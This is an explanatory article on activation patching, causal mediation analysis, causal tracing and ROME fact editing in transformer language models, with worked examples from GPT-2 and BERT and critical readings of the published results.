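# Activation patching, causal tracing and the learned interventions that followed

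## What does activation patching measure?

Activation patching is a technique for finding out which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies some of the internal numbers from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which studies the inside of a trained network to work out how it computes its answers. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for the technique, though other authors use some of these names for only one variant.

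### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads move information between tokens. At each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then brings in a weighted mix of information from their vectors. The MLP works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (these numbers are the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix.

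Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the token's vector without overwriting it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) leave out a rescaling step and write the stream after a given layer as the original token vector plus everything that heads and MLPs have added so far. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream at the final token into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function converts the logits into probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that each head and each MLP contributes a separate term to every logit because that final matrix is linear.

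A component is any part of the network whose output an experimenter can overwrite, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. Its activation is the vector or number it outputs at a given token of a given input. Experimenters can also overwrite the whole residual stream at one layer and token, and Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting at that coarse level before moving to single heads. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) distinguishes components, where computation happens, from features, the variables that activations represent. One head can carry several features and one feature can be spread over many heads, so a result about a head does not establish which features it carries.

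### Reading an activation and replacing it

Reading activations takes less compute than patching them. Researchers do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, from a model's activations. High accuracy shows that the property can be recovered from the activations, but not that the model uses it. The probe may be detecting something correlated with the property, as word frequency is with part of speech. Barez and colleagues point out that even when the activations do encode the property, that information can be left over from earlier processing and unused by any later layer.

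*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives an example of a model outputting a wrong answer while the right one was present in its activations. On trials where the model had picked the wrong answer from about fifty candidates, a probe on its last layer still recovered the right one with an accuracy of 0.739, 37 times chance.

To test whether a model uses the information in an activation, researchers change the activation and observe the output. The crudest change is to set it to zero, which damages all the information it holds. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example prompt, "The Colosseum is in", the activations carry the facts that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence states a location. Replacing an activation with the one from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. If the model is now more likely to predict "Paris", later layers must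 have used landmark information from that activation.

A probe can do well on activations that don't affect a model's answer and poorly on ones that do. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image transformer to count black squares and rectangles. The model cuts each picture into tiles, treats each tile as a token, and adds a CLS token that gathers the evidence for the final answer. In the last layers, probes on the tiles containing objects recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those activations left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the same tiles, but copying one object's activation from a two-object picture into the same object's place in a one-object picture changed the answer from 1 to 2. The object was in both pictures, so its activation must have carried information about the rest of the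 image.

The architecture explains part of this, because information can't move from a tile to the CLS token after the last attention layer. It doesn't explain the middle-layer result. Huang and Chang saw the same pattern in 20 image pairs, though only in one small model on artificial pictures. With three or four objects, patching single object tiles moved the count towards that of the source picture but didn't fully restore it, so the activations influenced the answer without holding an exact count.

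Researchers can combine the two methods. Amnesic probing deletes the information that a probe has located and checks whether the model gets worse. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarizes the finding from this work that a probe's accuracy need not reflect how much the task depends on the information. Barez and colleagues also describe taking only the part of an activation that a probe reads and copying it from one input to another, which tests whether that part is enough to change the answer.

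### Three runs and a score

A name-completion task used throughout this literature illustrates the procedure. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the name the second clause doesn't repeat. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) creates the corrupted prompt by replacing the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. The two prompts have the same number of tokens, so every activation in one has a counterpart in the other.

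The measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The numbers below are illustrative.

| Run | Second clause of the prompt | What the experimenter does | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | John gave a book to | Stores the activations | 4 |
| Corrupted | Mary gave a book to | Records the output | −2 |
| Patched | Mary gave a book to | Overwrites one head's output with its stored clean value | 2.5 |

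A clean value of 4 is realistic. Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small over 100,000 such sentences, and the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of them.

In the patched run, everything before the chosen head proceeds as in the corrupted run. At the head, the program replaces the computed output with the stored one. All later layers then compute from the altered residual stream, so the final change combines the head's direct effect on the logits with its indirect effect through later components. Ferrando and colleagues call this the head's total effect. Here the clean run is the source run, which supplies the activations, and the corrupted run is the base run, which receives them. Copying in the opposite direction measures a different effect. To survey all 144 heads, the experimenter stores the clean activations once and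 makes 144 patched runs, usually averaging over many prompt pairs. Zhang and Nanda averaged over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected when its effect was two standard deviations from the mean.

A shift of 4.5 logits means little without knowing how much there was to restore. Researchers therefore divide by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

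With the numbers above, this gives (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75, so copying one head's activation restored three quarters of the lost preference for "Mary".

A score near 0 means that the copy changed almost nothing. According to Zhao, a component that matters can still score 0 on its own, because the clean value may not fit the corrupted context or the behaviour may depend on several activations together. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information lies elsewhere, a less cautious and less well-founded reading.

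A score near 1 means that the copied activation was enough, in this context, to restore nearly all of the clean behaviour, but the component need not be the only cause. Patching the residual stream at the final token after the last layer always gives a score of exactly 1, because the model computes its next-token logits from that vector alone, so the result is uninformative. Scores also need not sum to 1. If two heads supply the same information and either is enough, both can score near 1.

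Scores outside this range are valid. If the patched run had given 5.5, the score would be 1.25, meaning that the patched model preferred "Mary" more strongly than the clean one did. A patched value of −3.5 would give −0.25, meaning that the clean activation pushed the model further towards "John". Wang and colleagues found heads with this opposite effect, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. Replacing these heads' output with output from sentences about three unrelated names raised the logit difference.

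Intermediate scores can also mislead. Suppose a patch damages the model so that it no longer favours either name. The logit difference rises from −2 to 0 and the score is 2/6, or 0.33, although the patch restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this false positive and recommend checking each answer's score separately. A small denominator can also inflate the score. If the corrupted prompt barely disturbs the model and the clean–corrupted gap is only 0.2, a trivial shift of 0.1 counts as half of the behaviour.

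### What the score is relative to

A patching score describes a contrast between two prompts, so whatever they share cancels out. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) says that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". In both sentences about John and Mary, the next word should be a name, so patching between them will not reveal how the model determines that a name comes next. Both also contain a repeated name. To find the heads that detect the repetition, the experimenter needs a different corrupted prompt, such as one in which "Alice" gives the book and no name occurs twice. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish the two politicians but misses any that only establish that the answer is a country.

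The score also depends on the output measure. Suppose a head's clean activation raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" by the same amount. The head scores 0 on the logit difference. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* computes the same ratio from the logit of the right answer alone, which would give the head a score above 0. Both scores are correct, but the logit difference captures only what decides between the two names, while the single logit also captures whatever makes the right name more likely in general.

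The third dependence, on the chosen set of prompts, is the easiest to forget, because an average over hundreds of sentences can seem to describe the whole task. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, tested this on subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. They estimated which connections in the model mattered most for each of 1,000 prompts written from different sentence templates. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap in the important connections within each group and almost none between them. Results also depended on the template in the name-completion task and in a second model. Wu and colleagues ranked the connections with a gradient-based estimate instead of patching each one, so this is indirect evidence about patching scores. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that an average over templates describes any single computation,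 and a score measured on one template may not carry over to another, even if a person would call both the same task.

### What can be learned instead of chosen

In the procedure above, the experimenter picks the component by hand, replaces its whole activation, and takes the new value from another run. A learned intervention makes one or more of these choices by fitting numbers with gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks. It can learn which components to patch. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small allow 2^144 different sets, about 2 × 10^43, which is too many to try one by one. A mask instead gives each component a number that controls whether it is patched, and gradient descent adjusts all the numbers together. A learned intervention can also select directions inside a component. Ferrando and colleagues describe distributed alignment search, which learns which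 part of an activation vector to swap while the rest stays in place. The replacement values can be fitted too, since zero, an average over many inputs and a copy from another run are all conventions. Fitting introduces risks that plain copying does not have. Barez and colleagues note that learned masks can vary with chance and with training settings such as the learning rate, and they cite a finding that a sufficiently flexible mapping can match even an untrained, randomly initialised network to a causal model of the researcher's choosing.

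## Where did activation patching come from?

Two papers from 2020 made copying activations a general method for studying language models. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) wanted to measure how much of a model's gender bias passes through each of its parts. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) wanted to know whether a model reaches its answers by a particular algorithm. Both papers cite the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, and the second also cites the first.

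### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis is a set of statistical methods for separating the routes by which a cause produces its effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) uses the example of a drug that gives patients headaches, which they treat with aspirin. The aspirin may also change the course of the disease. The drug can therefore affect the disease both directly and indirectly through the aspirin, which is called the mediator.

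To isolate the direct effect, an experimenter can give every patient the same dose of aspirin and compare treated with untreated patients. Pearl calls the result the controlled direct effect. For the natural direct effect, each patient instead gets the dose of aspirin they would have taken without the drug. The indirect effect has no controlled version, because holding other variables constant never blocks the direct route. Pearl proposes withholding the drug and giving each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken if treated.

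Let x* be the reference condition (no drug), x the changed condition (drug), Z(x) the value the mediator takes under x, and Y the outcome. Averaged over patients:

- total effect = Y(x) − Y(x*)
- natural direct effect = Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*)
- natural indirect effect = Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*)

The third line describes activation patching, in which the base run receives the input x* and one component takes the value it had in a source run on x. Robins and Greenland defined such effects for epidemiology in 1992. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), they called them the "pure direct effect" and "total indirect effect", and Pearl introduced the word "natural".

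Natural effects are hard to measure in medicine because the experimenter has to know how much aspirin the same patient would take both with and without the drug, which means testing each patient twice. Vig and colleagues point out that a trained network doesn't have this problem, because researchers can run the same sentence through it under any number of interventions.

The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. Suppose also that aspirin alone does nothing. Treatment cures this patient, but the natural direct effect (drug without aspirin) and the natural indirect effect (aspirin without drug) are both zero. Pearl proves that the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from treated to untreated. Here the reverse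 change takes the aspirin away from a treated patient, which undoes the whole cure. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines the indirect effect in treated patients, so the two parts always sum to the total. In patching terms, the two definitions differ in which run receives the copied activation. A component that works only in combination with others can therefore score zero in one direction and account for the entire effect in the other.

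### Switching off single units

Researchers were altering the insides of neural networks before anyone applied these definitions to language models. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) dates the first signs of the current wave of this work to 2017 and 2018. In those years, several groups forced individual neurons on or off in image generators and word representations, and another used a probe's gradients to modify a language model's activations.

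Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, did this systematically in an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older architecture that reads text word by word and carries information forward in memory cells. The model had 1,300 units in two layers. The task was to pick the right verb form in sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy", where a singular noun stands between the plural subject and its verb. The researchers set each unit's activation to zero, one unit at a time, and measured accuracy again.

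Removing either of two units had a large effect. Without unit 776, accuracy on sentences like the one above fell from 92% to 48%, about chance. Without unit 988, accuracy on the opposite pattern, a singular subject followed by a plural noun, fell from 87% to 54%. Each unit mattered only for subjects of one grammatical number. In simple sentences, where the verb follows the subject closely, removing any single unit made little difference, and a linear classifier could still recover the subject's number from the rest of the network for a few words after the subject.

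The method revealed the singular unit, 988, only on the purpose-built sentences. On a test set drawn from natural text, zeroing unit 776 cut accuracy from 94% to 75%, but zeroing unit 988 had no comparable effect. A follow-up, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), also zeroed units in groups, ranking the units in 20 models trained on Italian by their individual effects and removing the top ones together. Removing three units out of 1,300 lowered mean accuracy on the hard sentences to between 52% and 56%.

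Lakretz and colleagues describe their approach as inspired by neuroscience and don't use the language of mediation. In Pearl's terms, zeroing a unit is like prescribing one fixed dose to everybody. It tests whether the model works without the unit's normal activity, but it doesn't measure how much of the effect of a particular input change passes through that unit.

### The nurse and the man

Vig and colleagues measured exactly that. Their treatment is an edit to a sentence, the mediator is a part of the network, and the outcome is a ratio of two probabilities. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, so the ratio of the less stereotypical word to the more stereotypical one is 3.1 / 22.4 ≈ 0.14. A ratio of 1 would mean no preference. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. The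 total effect is the proportional change:

13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

Vig and colleagues measure the natural indirect effect by keeping the sentence about the nurse and giving one component the value it has in the sentence about the man. If that alone raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, the indirect effect would be 0.28 / 0.14 − 1 = 1. They measure the natural direct effect by running the sentence about the man while holding the component at its value for the nurse. Pearl works with differences but also allows ratios and proportional changes. Vig and colleagues chose the proportional change because the raw ratios varied so much from sentence to sentence.

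They used five sizes of GPT-2, from 82 million to 1.56 billion parameters, and two main kinds of data. The Professions set has 2,873 sentences, made by combining 17 templates, such as "The … said that", with 169 occupations. The edit replaces stereotypically female occupations with "man" and stereotypically male ones with "woman". On these sentences the mean total effect in GPT-2 small was 112.3, but it was much larger for stereotypically female occupations (129.4) than for stereotypically male ones (15.2). The mean was only 0.12 in a copy of the model with random weights, so training produced nearly all of the effect. The effect tended to be larger for occupations that people had rated as more stereotyped.

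The second kind of data comes from Winobias, a collection of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", the continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" implies the farmer. The edit changes "she" to "he". Effects here were far smaller, 0.25 in GPT-2 small and 1.05 in the largest model. For their main results, Vig and colleagues dropped sentences with a negative total effect, then the quarter of the rest with the smallest effects. That left 87 of 160 sentences for GPT-2 small and roughly doubled the mean total effect, from 0.115 to 0.249. The head results below therefore come from sentences chosen because the model responded to them in the expected direction.

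The Winobias experiments treated attention heads as mediators and copied their attention weights, which determine how much a head takes from each earlier word. Later patching studies usually copy a head's output instead. The largest effects came from a few heads in the middle layers. Of the top three in GPT-2 small, one attended to the stereotypical candidate for the pronoun, another to the words just after that candidate, and the third to the other candidate.

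The Professions experiments treated neurons as mediators. "Neuron" here means one number in the vector that represents the occupation word at a given layer. The layers include the embedding layer, where the word first becomes a vector. The strongest effects were in the embedding layer and the layer after it.

### Choosing a set of components

Measuring each component's effect separately doesn't show how many components are needed to produce the whole effect. There are too many possible sets to test them all, so Vig and colleagues searched with two hand-written rules. Top-k selection measures each component alone, ranks them by effect, and takes the k highest. Greedy selection starts with the component that has the largest effect, then repeatedly adds whichever remaining component increases the total effect most. Later work trained a mask to select components instead.

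Greedy selection accounts for overlap between heads. If two heads supply the same information, top-k may take both, while greedy selection measures how little the second adds to the first. It needs more interventions, since picking 10 heads this way takes 144 + 143 + … + 135 = 1,395 per sentence, compared with 144 to rank the heads once. It can also miss a pair of heads that matter only together, because neither looks useful when tried alone. Mathematicians have proved that for some problems a greedy choice reaches at least 63% of the best possible value, but the proof requires that adding a component never hurts and that each addition brings diminishing returns. Vig and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds here.

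In GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 heads matched the effect of intervening on all 144 at once, and the first six heads that greedy selection picked were all in layers 4 and 5. This is good evidence that the effect is concentrated in a few heads, but the other 134 may still contribute. Many heads reduce the effect, so the figure for all 144 is a net effect. A few heads that all increase the effect can match that figure even if some of the remaining heads increase it and others reduce it.

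For neurons, greedy selection took too much computation, so they used top-k and added neurons 96 at a time. About 4% of the neurons in GPT-2 small were enough to match the joint effect of all of them. This is less striking than it sounds because a set about twice that size was certain to work. The two sentences differ in a single word, so copying that word's entire embedding turns one sentence into the other and reproduces the total effect. The embedding is one of 13 layers of equal size, so it contains 7.7% of the neurons. The embedding and the first layer supplied 57% of the selected neurons.

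Concentration in a few heads also appeared in Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other models that predict the next word. In BERT, which fills in gaps in text, the concentration depended on how the researchers scored multi-word continuations.

### Do neurons amplify one another?

Vig and colleagues also concluded that neurons amplify one another's effects, because the effects of single neurons in GPT-2 small sum to 4.0, while intervening on all the neurons together gives an effect of 112.3. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the effect is measured as a ratio, and independent changes to a ratio multiply rather than add.

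The logarithm of the ratio is the log-odds of "he" against "she", which equals the logit difference between the two words. Suppose many neurons each add a small, fixed amount to the log-odds and don't interact. A joint effect of 112.3 means that together they multiply the ratio by 113.3, so their contributions to the log-odds sum to ln(113.3) ≈ 4.7. For a very small change, the proportional effect on the ratio nearly equals the change in log-odds. The single-neuron effects would therefore also sum to about 4.7, far below the joint effect of 112.3, even without synergy.

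The first two columns of numbers below come from Vig and colleagues. The last applies this calculation, which is not theirs, to each model.

| Model | Sum of single-neuron effects | Joint effect | Expected sum without interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 distilled | 6.8 | 130.9 | 4.9 |
| GPT-2 small | 4.0 | 112.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-2 medium | 3.5 | 116.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.1 | 96.9 | 4.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.9 | 225.2 | 5.4 |

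In GPT-2 small, the joint effect is 28 times the sum, but it would be 24 times the sum even with no interaction. In the two largest models, the sum is about half of what independence predicts, so real synergy could play a larger part.

The calculation is rough. The published figures are averages over sentences, and the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so the last column is probably too high. Adding up effects across layers introduces the opposite error. The residual stream carries much of the same signal from layer to layer, so the sum counts that signal several times, which could hide some synergy. Comparing changes in log-odds sentence by sentence, within a single layer, would be a fairer test. The claim of synergy among neurons is unproven on the published averages.

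The same point affects the comparison with attention heads. Vig and colleagues found that the heads' separate effects sum to within 0.7% to 11.3% of their joint effect, and inferred that heads work mostly independently. But effects on Winobias are small, and small effects are nearly equal whether measured as ratios or in log-odds. A total effect of 0.25, for example, is a change of 0.22 in log-odds. Heads may look independent and neurons synergistic partly because the neurons were tested on a dataset that produces much larger effects.

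Vig and colleagues also found that the direct and indirect effects of heads roughly add up to the total effect, which Pearl's theory guarantees only for linear models. To see why, they measured each head's indirect effect in both the original and the edited sentence. The two values largely agreed, with a fitted slope of 1.04 but considerable scatter (R² = 0.78). So for these heads and sentences, copying in either direction had about the same effect on average.

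### Swaps that test an algorithm

Geiger, Richardson and Potts started from a theory of how a model might solve natural language inference, a task in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second. In each of their 2,678 examples, the second sentence replaces one word of the first with a more general or more specific one. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers". Without "not", the second would entail the first. A short algorithm solves every example: find the relation between the two swapped words, store it in a variable, and reverse it if the sentence contains "not".

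The model was BERT, trained further on such examples. If BERT follows this algorithm, some activation in it should correspond to the stored variable. Geiger and colleagues tested this with a method they named interchange intervention. They ran BERT on one example, replaced the vector at a chosen location with the one from a second example, and compared the new answer with the algorithm's prediction. The answer should flip if the word relations in the two examples are opposite, and stay the same if the relations match, even though the words differ.

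They considered 36 locations, covering three tokens in each of 12 layers. Probes recovered the word relation from all but two of them, so probing did little to narrow the search. The researchers tried swaps at all 36, chose the most promising location, and ran about seven million swaps there, one for every ordered pair of examples. They then searched for groups of examples within which every swap matched the algorithm, and the largest had 98, 63, 47 and 37 members. If swaps changed the answer at random, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would be below 10^−8. Random effects are an easy baseline to beat, though, because similar words produce similar vectors in any trained model. The largest group also contains under 4% of the dataset. The evidence supports the claim in the paper's title, that models "partially embed" the theory, but nothing stronger.

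*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gave the method a formal basis. Its introductory example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y at some location and then adds z. The experimenter runs the network on (1, 2, 3), which normally gives 6, but replaces the activation at that location with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the location holds x + y, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If it held only y, the output would be 1 + 5 + 3 = 9. An effect size shows only that the output changed, while the exact value distinguishes between hypotheses. If the output matches the prediction for all pairs of inputs, and a similar test succeeds for the location that holds z, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This means it is a simpler model whose variables respond to interventions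 just as the matching parts of the network do.

They applied this to harder inference problems with several quantifiers and negations, where a BERT model reached 88.5% accuracy and an LSTM 46.3%. For each step of a tree-shaped algorithm, they took 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly, ran swaps between all of them, and looked for the largest group in which every swap matched the algorithm's prediction. These groups were much larger in BERT than in the LSTM for almost every step. Using probes, they again found the relevant information nearly everywhere, although the swaps showed that the network used it at only a few locations. One weakness is that a group needed only one pair in which the swap changed the answer, so a large group can consist mostly of pairs where the algorithm predicts no change and the network's answer stays the same. The researchers also had to guess where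 each variable might be and test whole vectors there. Distributed alignment search later replaced this process with a learned search.

### One operation, many names

Vig's group and Geiger's group performed the same operation. Vig's group compared the result with the unpatched output to measure the size of each component's effect, which does not show what the component represents. Geiger's group compared it with an algorithm's prediction, so they needed a hypothesis before the experiment began. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues later brought the two approaches together in a theoretical paper, *Causal Abstraction* (2025), by treating mediation analysis as a test of the simplest possible algorithm, a chain in which the input sets one intermediate variable and that variable sets the output.

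Other researchers added names for their own variants, most of them in 2022:

| Name | Early use | What it meant there |
|---|---|---|
| Causal mediation analysis | Vig and colleagues, 2020 | Measuring direct and indirect effects through a component |
| Interchange intervention | Geiger and colleagues, 2020 | Swapping activations to test a stated algorithm |
| Causal tracing | Meng and colleagues, 2022 | Adding noise to the input, then restoring clean activations |
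| Resample ablation | Chan and colleagues, 2022 | Replacing an activation with its value on another input |
| Path patching | Wang and colleagues, 2022 | Patching only the signal that one component sends to another |

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes resample ablation from mean ablation. Mean ablation inserts an average activation, while resample ablation inserts real activations one at a time and averages their effects, so the network never receives an artificial value. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) uses "causal tracing" for copying from clean to corrupted runs and "resample ablation" for the opposite direction. "Path patching" also has more than one meaning. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), Wang and colleagues used a simplified version that covers one connection at a time, while later papers used the name for a more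 general procedure.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats activation patching, causal tracing and interchange interventions as one technique, and says it supports "definitive causal claims". That is too strong unless the claims are limited to a particular pair of inputs. The labels for the two runs also vary. The run that receives the activation is the "base" in Geiger's papers, the "destination" in Heimersheim and Nanda's, and the "target" in *PatchLens*. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against the name "causal tracing" because some authors use it for any copying from a clean run into a corrupted one, and others use it only for the version with noise.

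## How does causal tracing find where a model recalls a fact?

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where a language model recalls facts. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The model completes the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". That word appears nowhere in the prompt, unlike the answer in the name-completion task, so the model must get it from its weights. Meng and colleagues describe each fact as a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (its location) and an object (Seattle). The prompt gives the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the object.

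### Noise on the subject, then one clean state

Causal tracing uses the same three runs as the name-completion example, but corrupts the prompt with noise instead of changing a word. Before the first layer, the program adds Gaussian noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. The model loses information about which landmark the prompt names, so "Seattle" becomes less likely. In the third, restored run, the program keeps the noise but restores the clean residual stream at one token after one layer. Meng and colleagues measure the indirect effect of that state as the resulting rise in the probability of the correct object, instead of using the logit difference.

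*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) traced the similar prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". Noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring one state brought the probability back to 0.4, that state's indirect effect would be 0.399.

The program repeats the restored run for every token at every layer, which gives a grid of indirect effects. Because the noise is random, Meng and colleagues drew ten samples of it for each prompt. A ten-token prompt in GPT-2 XL therefore requires 10 tokens × 48 layers × 10 noise samples = 4,800 restored runs.

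The noise has to be strong. At one standard deviation instead of three, the model still answered nearly as well as it did without noise, so there was too little loss for the restored states to reverse. The overall pattern held under several other changes, such as drawing noise that matched the real spread of the embeddings or also corrupting the token after the subject. Many researchers swap in another subject's name instead of adding noise, and the two methods can give different results.

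### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues averaged the traces of 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The mean probability of the right object was 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.47% in the corrupted runs. They report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

Restoring single states had large effects in two places: the last token of the prompt, in the late layers, and the last token of the subject, in the middle layers. The first is expected, because the model computes its prediction from that token. At the second, the average effect peaked at layer 15, at 8.7 points, or 47% of the total effect. In this prompt, the last subject token is "le", because the model's vocabulary splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le". A state in a GPT model depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so the state at "le" cannot depend on "is in downtown", the later words that specify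 which fact about the Space Needle to recall.

The residual stream at layer 15 contains everything that earlier layers have added. To separate the contributions, Meng and colleagues restored MLP outputs and attention outputs instead of the whole stream. Restoring the output of any single layer had a negligible effect, so they restored the outputs of ten adjacent layers at a time: a given layer, the four before it and the five after it.

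| Restored activations | Token | Layer at the peak | Average indirect effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One residual-stream state | Last of the subject | 15 | 8.7 |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last of the subject | 17 (centre) | 6.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last of the subject | not given | 1.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last of the prompt | 32 (centre) | 8.0 |

The 8.0 is the 16.5% reported in the appendix minus the corrupted average. The appendix also reports that restoring the stream at layer 15 raises the probability to 15.0%, which would make the effect 6.5 points instead of 8.7. This may be a slip, because the appendix gives the same 15.0% for the MLP windows, where it does fit.

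The ten-layer window limits how precisely these results can locate recall. They are good evidence that MLPs matter more than attention at the end of the subject, but the MLP peak covers layers 13 to 22, about a fifth of the model. Since no single MLP output had much effect, the traces already suggested that the information builds up over several layers.

The averages also hide variation between facts. When Meng and colleagues picked the best state at the last subject token separately for each prompt, the probability rose to 19.5%, an effect of 11.0 points. Part of the difference from 8.7 comes from facts that peak at other layers, and part from picking the maximum of noisy measurements. Some facts also peak at other tokens. The decisive token is "Windows" for the maker of "Windows Media Player", in the first word for the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric", and in the title "Madame" for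 the place where Madame de Montesson died. In that last case, the model may well be guessing from a French title instead of recalling a fact about this person. Causal tracing doesn't distinguish between the two, because it finds the states that restore the answer regardless of how the model arrived at it.

### Cutting out the MLPs

A clean state at the subject's last token can influence the answer in two ways. Attention heads can carry its contents directly to later tokens, or later MLPs can first compute something new from it. To separate these routes, Meng and colleagues recorded every MLP's output at that token in the corrupted run. They then restored a clean state there as before, but fixed the outputs of all later MLPs at that token to the recorded values. This severed the MLPs from the restored state, while attention heads could still read it.

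With the MLPs severed, restoring states in the lowest layers had almost no effect, while restoring states in higher layers worked nearly as well as before. Severing attention instead did not produce this difference between layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that states in the lowest layers identify the subject, and that MLPs in the middle layers use those states to look up the subject's properties and add them to the residual stream. By the higher layers those properties are already present, and attention copies them to the end of the prompt.

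Severed MLPs still add vectors computed for a noisy subject, which may interfere with the restored clean state. A state restored at layer 5 has 42 of these MLPs after it, while one restored at layer 30 has only 17, so interference alone could weaken early states more than late ones. Severing attention instead creates the same imbalance but shows no such contrast between early and late states, which counts against this explanation. However, attention contributes little at that token, so it's not a perfect control.

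The same pattern appears in other models, though the layers differ. Meng and colleagues found it in GPT-2 models of other sizes, in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and in GPT-NeoX (20 billion). Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, reproduced both the traces and the severing test on Google's Gemma-2-2B. The gap between severing MLPs and severing attention was largest in layers 3 to 10, which they used for their own edits. They kept the ten-layer window, which covers 38% of Gemma's 26 layers, so it locates the effect even less precisely than in GPT-2 XL.

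According to *Moir* (2026), the effect peaks at layer 4 in Llama-3.1-8B and is spread over layers 8 to 14 in OLMo2-7B. In Qwen3, the peak moves from layer 8 to layer 14 after the model is trained to follow instructions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In these models, recall is spread over more layers and tokens.

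### Editing the fact to check the location

Causal tracing measures activations, but a model stores its facts in weights. Meng and colleagues developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test whether the MLPs they had found store facts. ROME rewrites a single fact by changing the second matrix of one MLP. They treat this matrix as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is the pattern of neuron activations for a subject, and the value is the vector the MLP outputs.

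To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first computes the key by averaging the neuron activations at the subject's last token over 50 short random contexts. It then uses gradient descent to find the value, an output vector that makes the model predict "Paris" while barely changing how it continues "Space Needle is a". This step is a learned intervention because it fits a replacement activation instead of copying one from another run. Finally, ROME changes the matrix so that this key produces this value, while disturbing other stored pairs as little as possible. The change is "rank one", meaning that it is the product of one column vector and one row vector.

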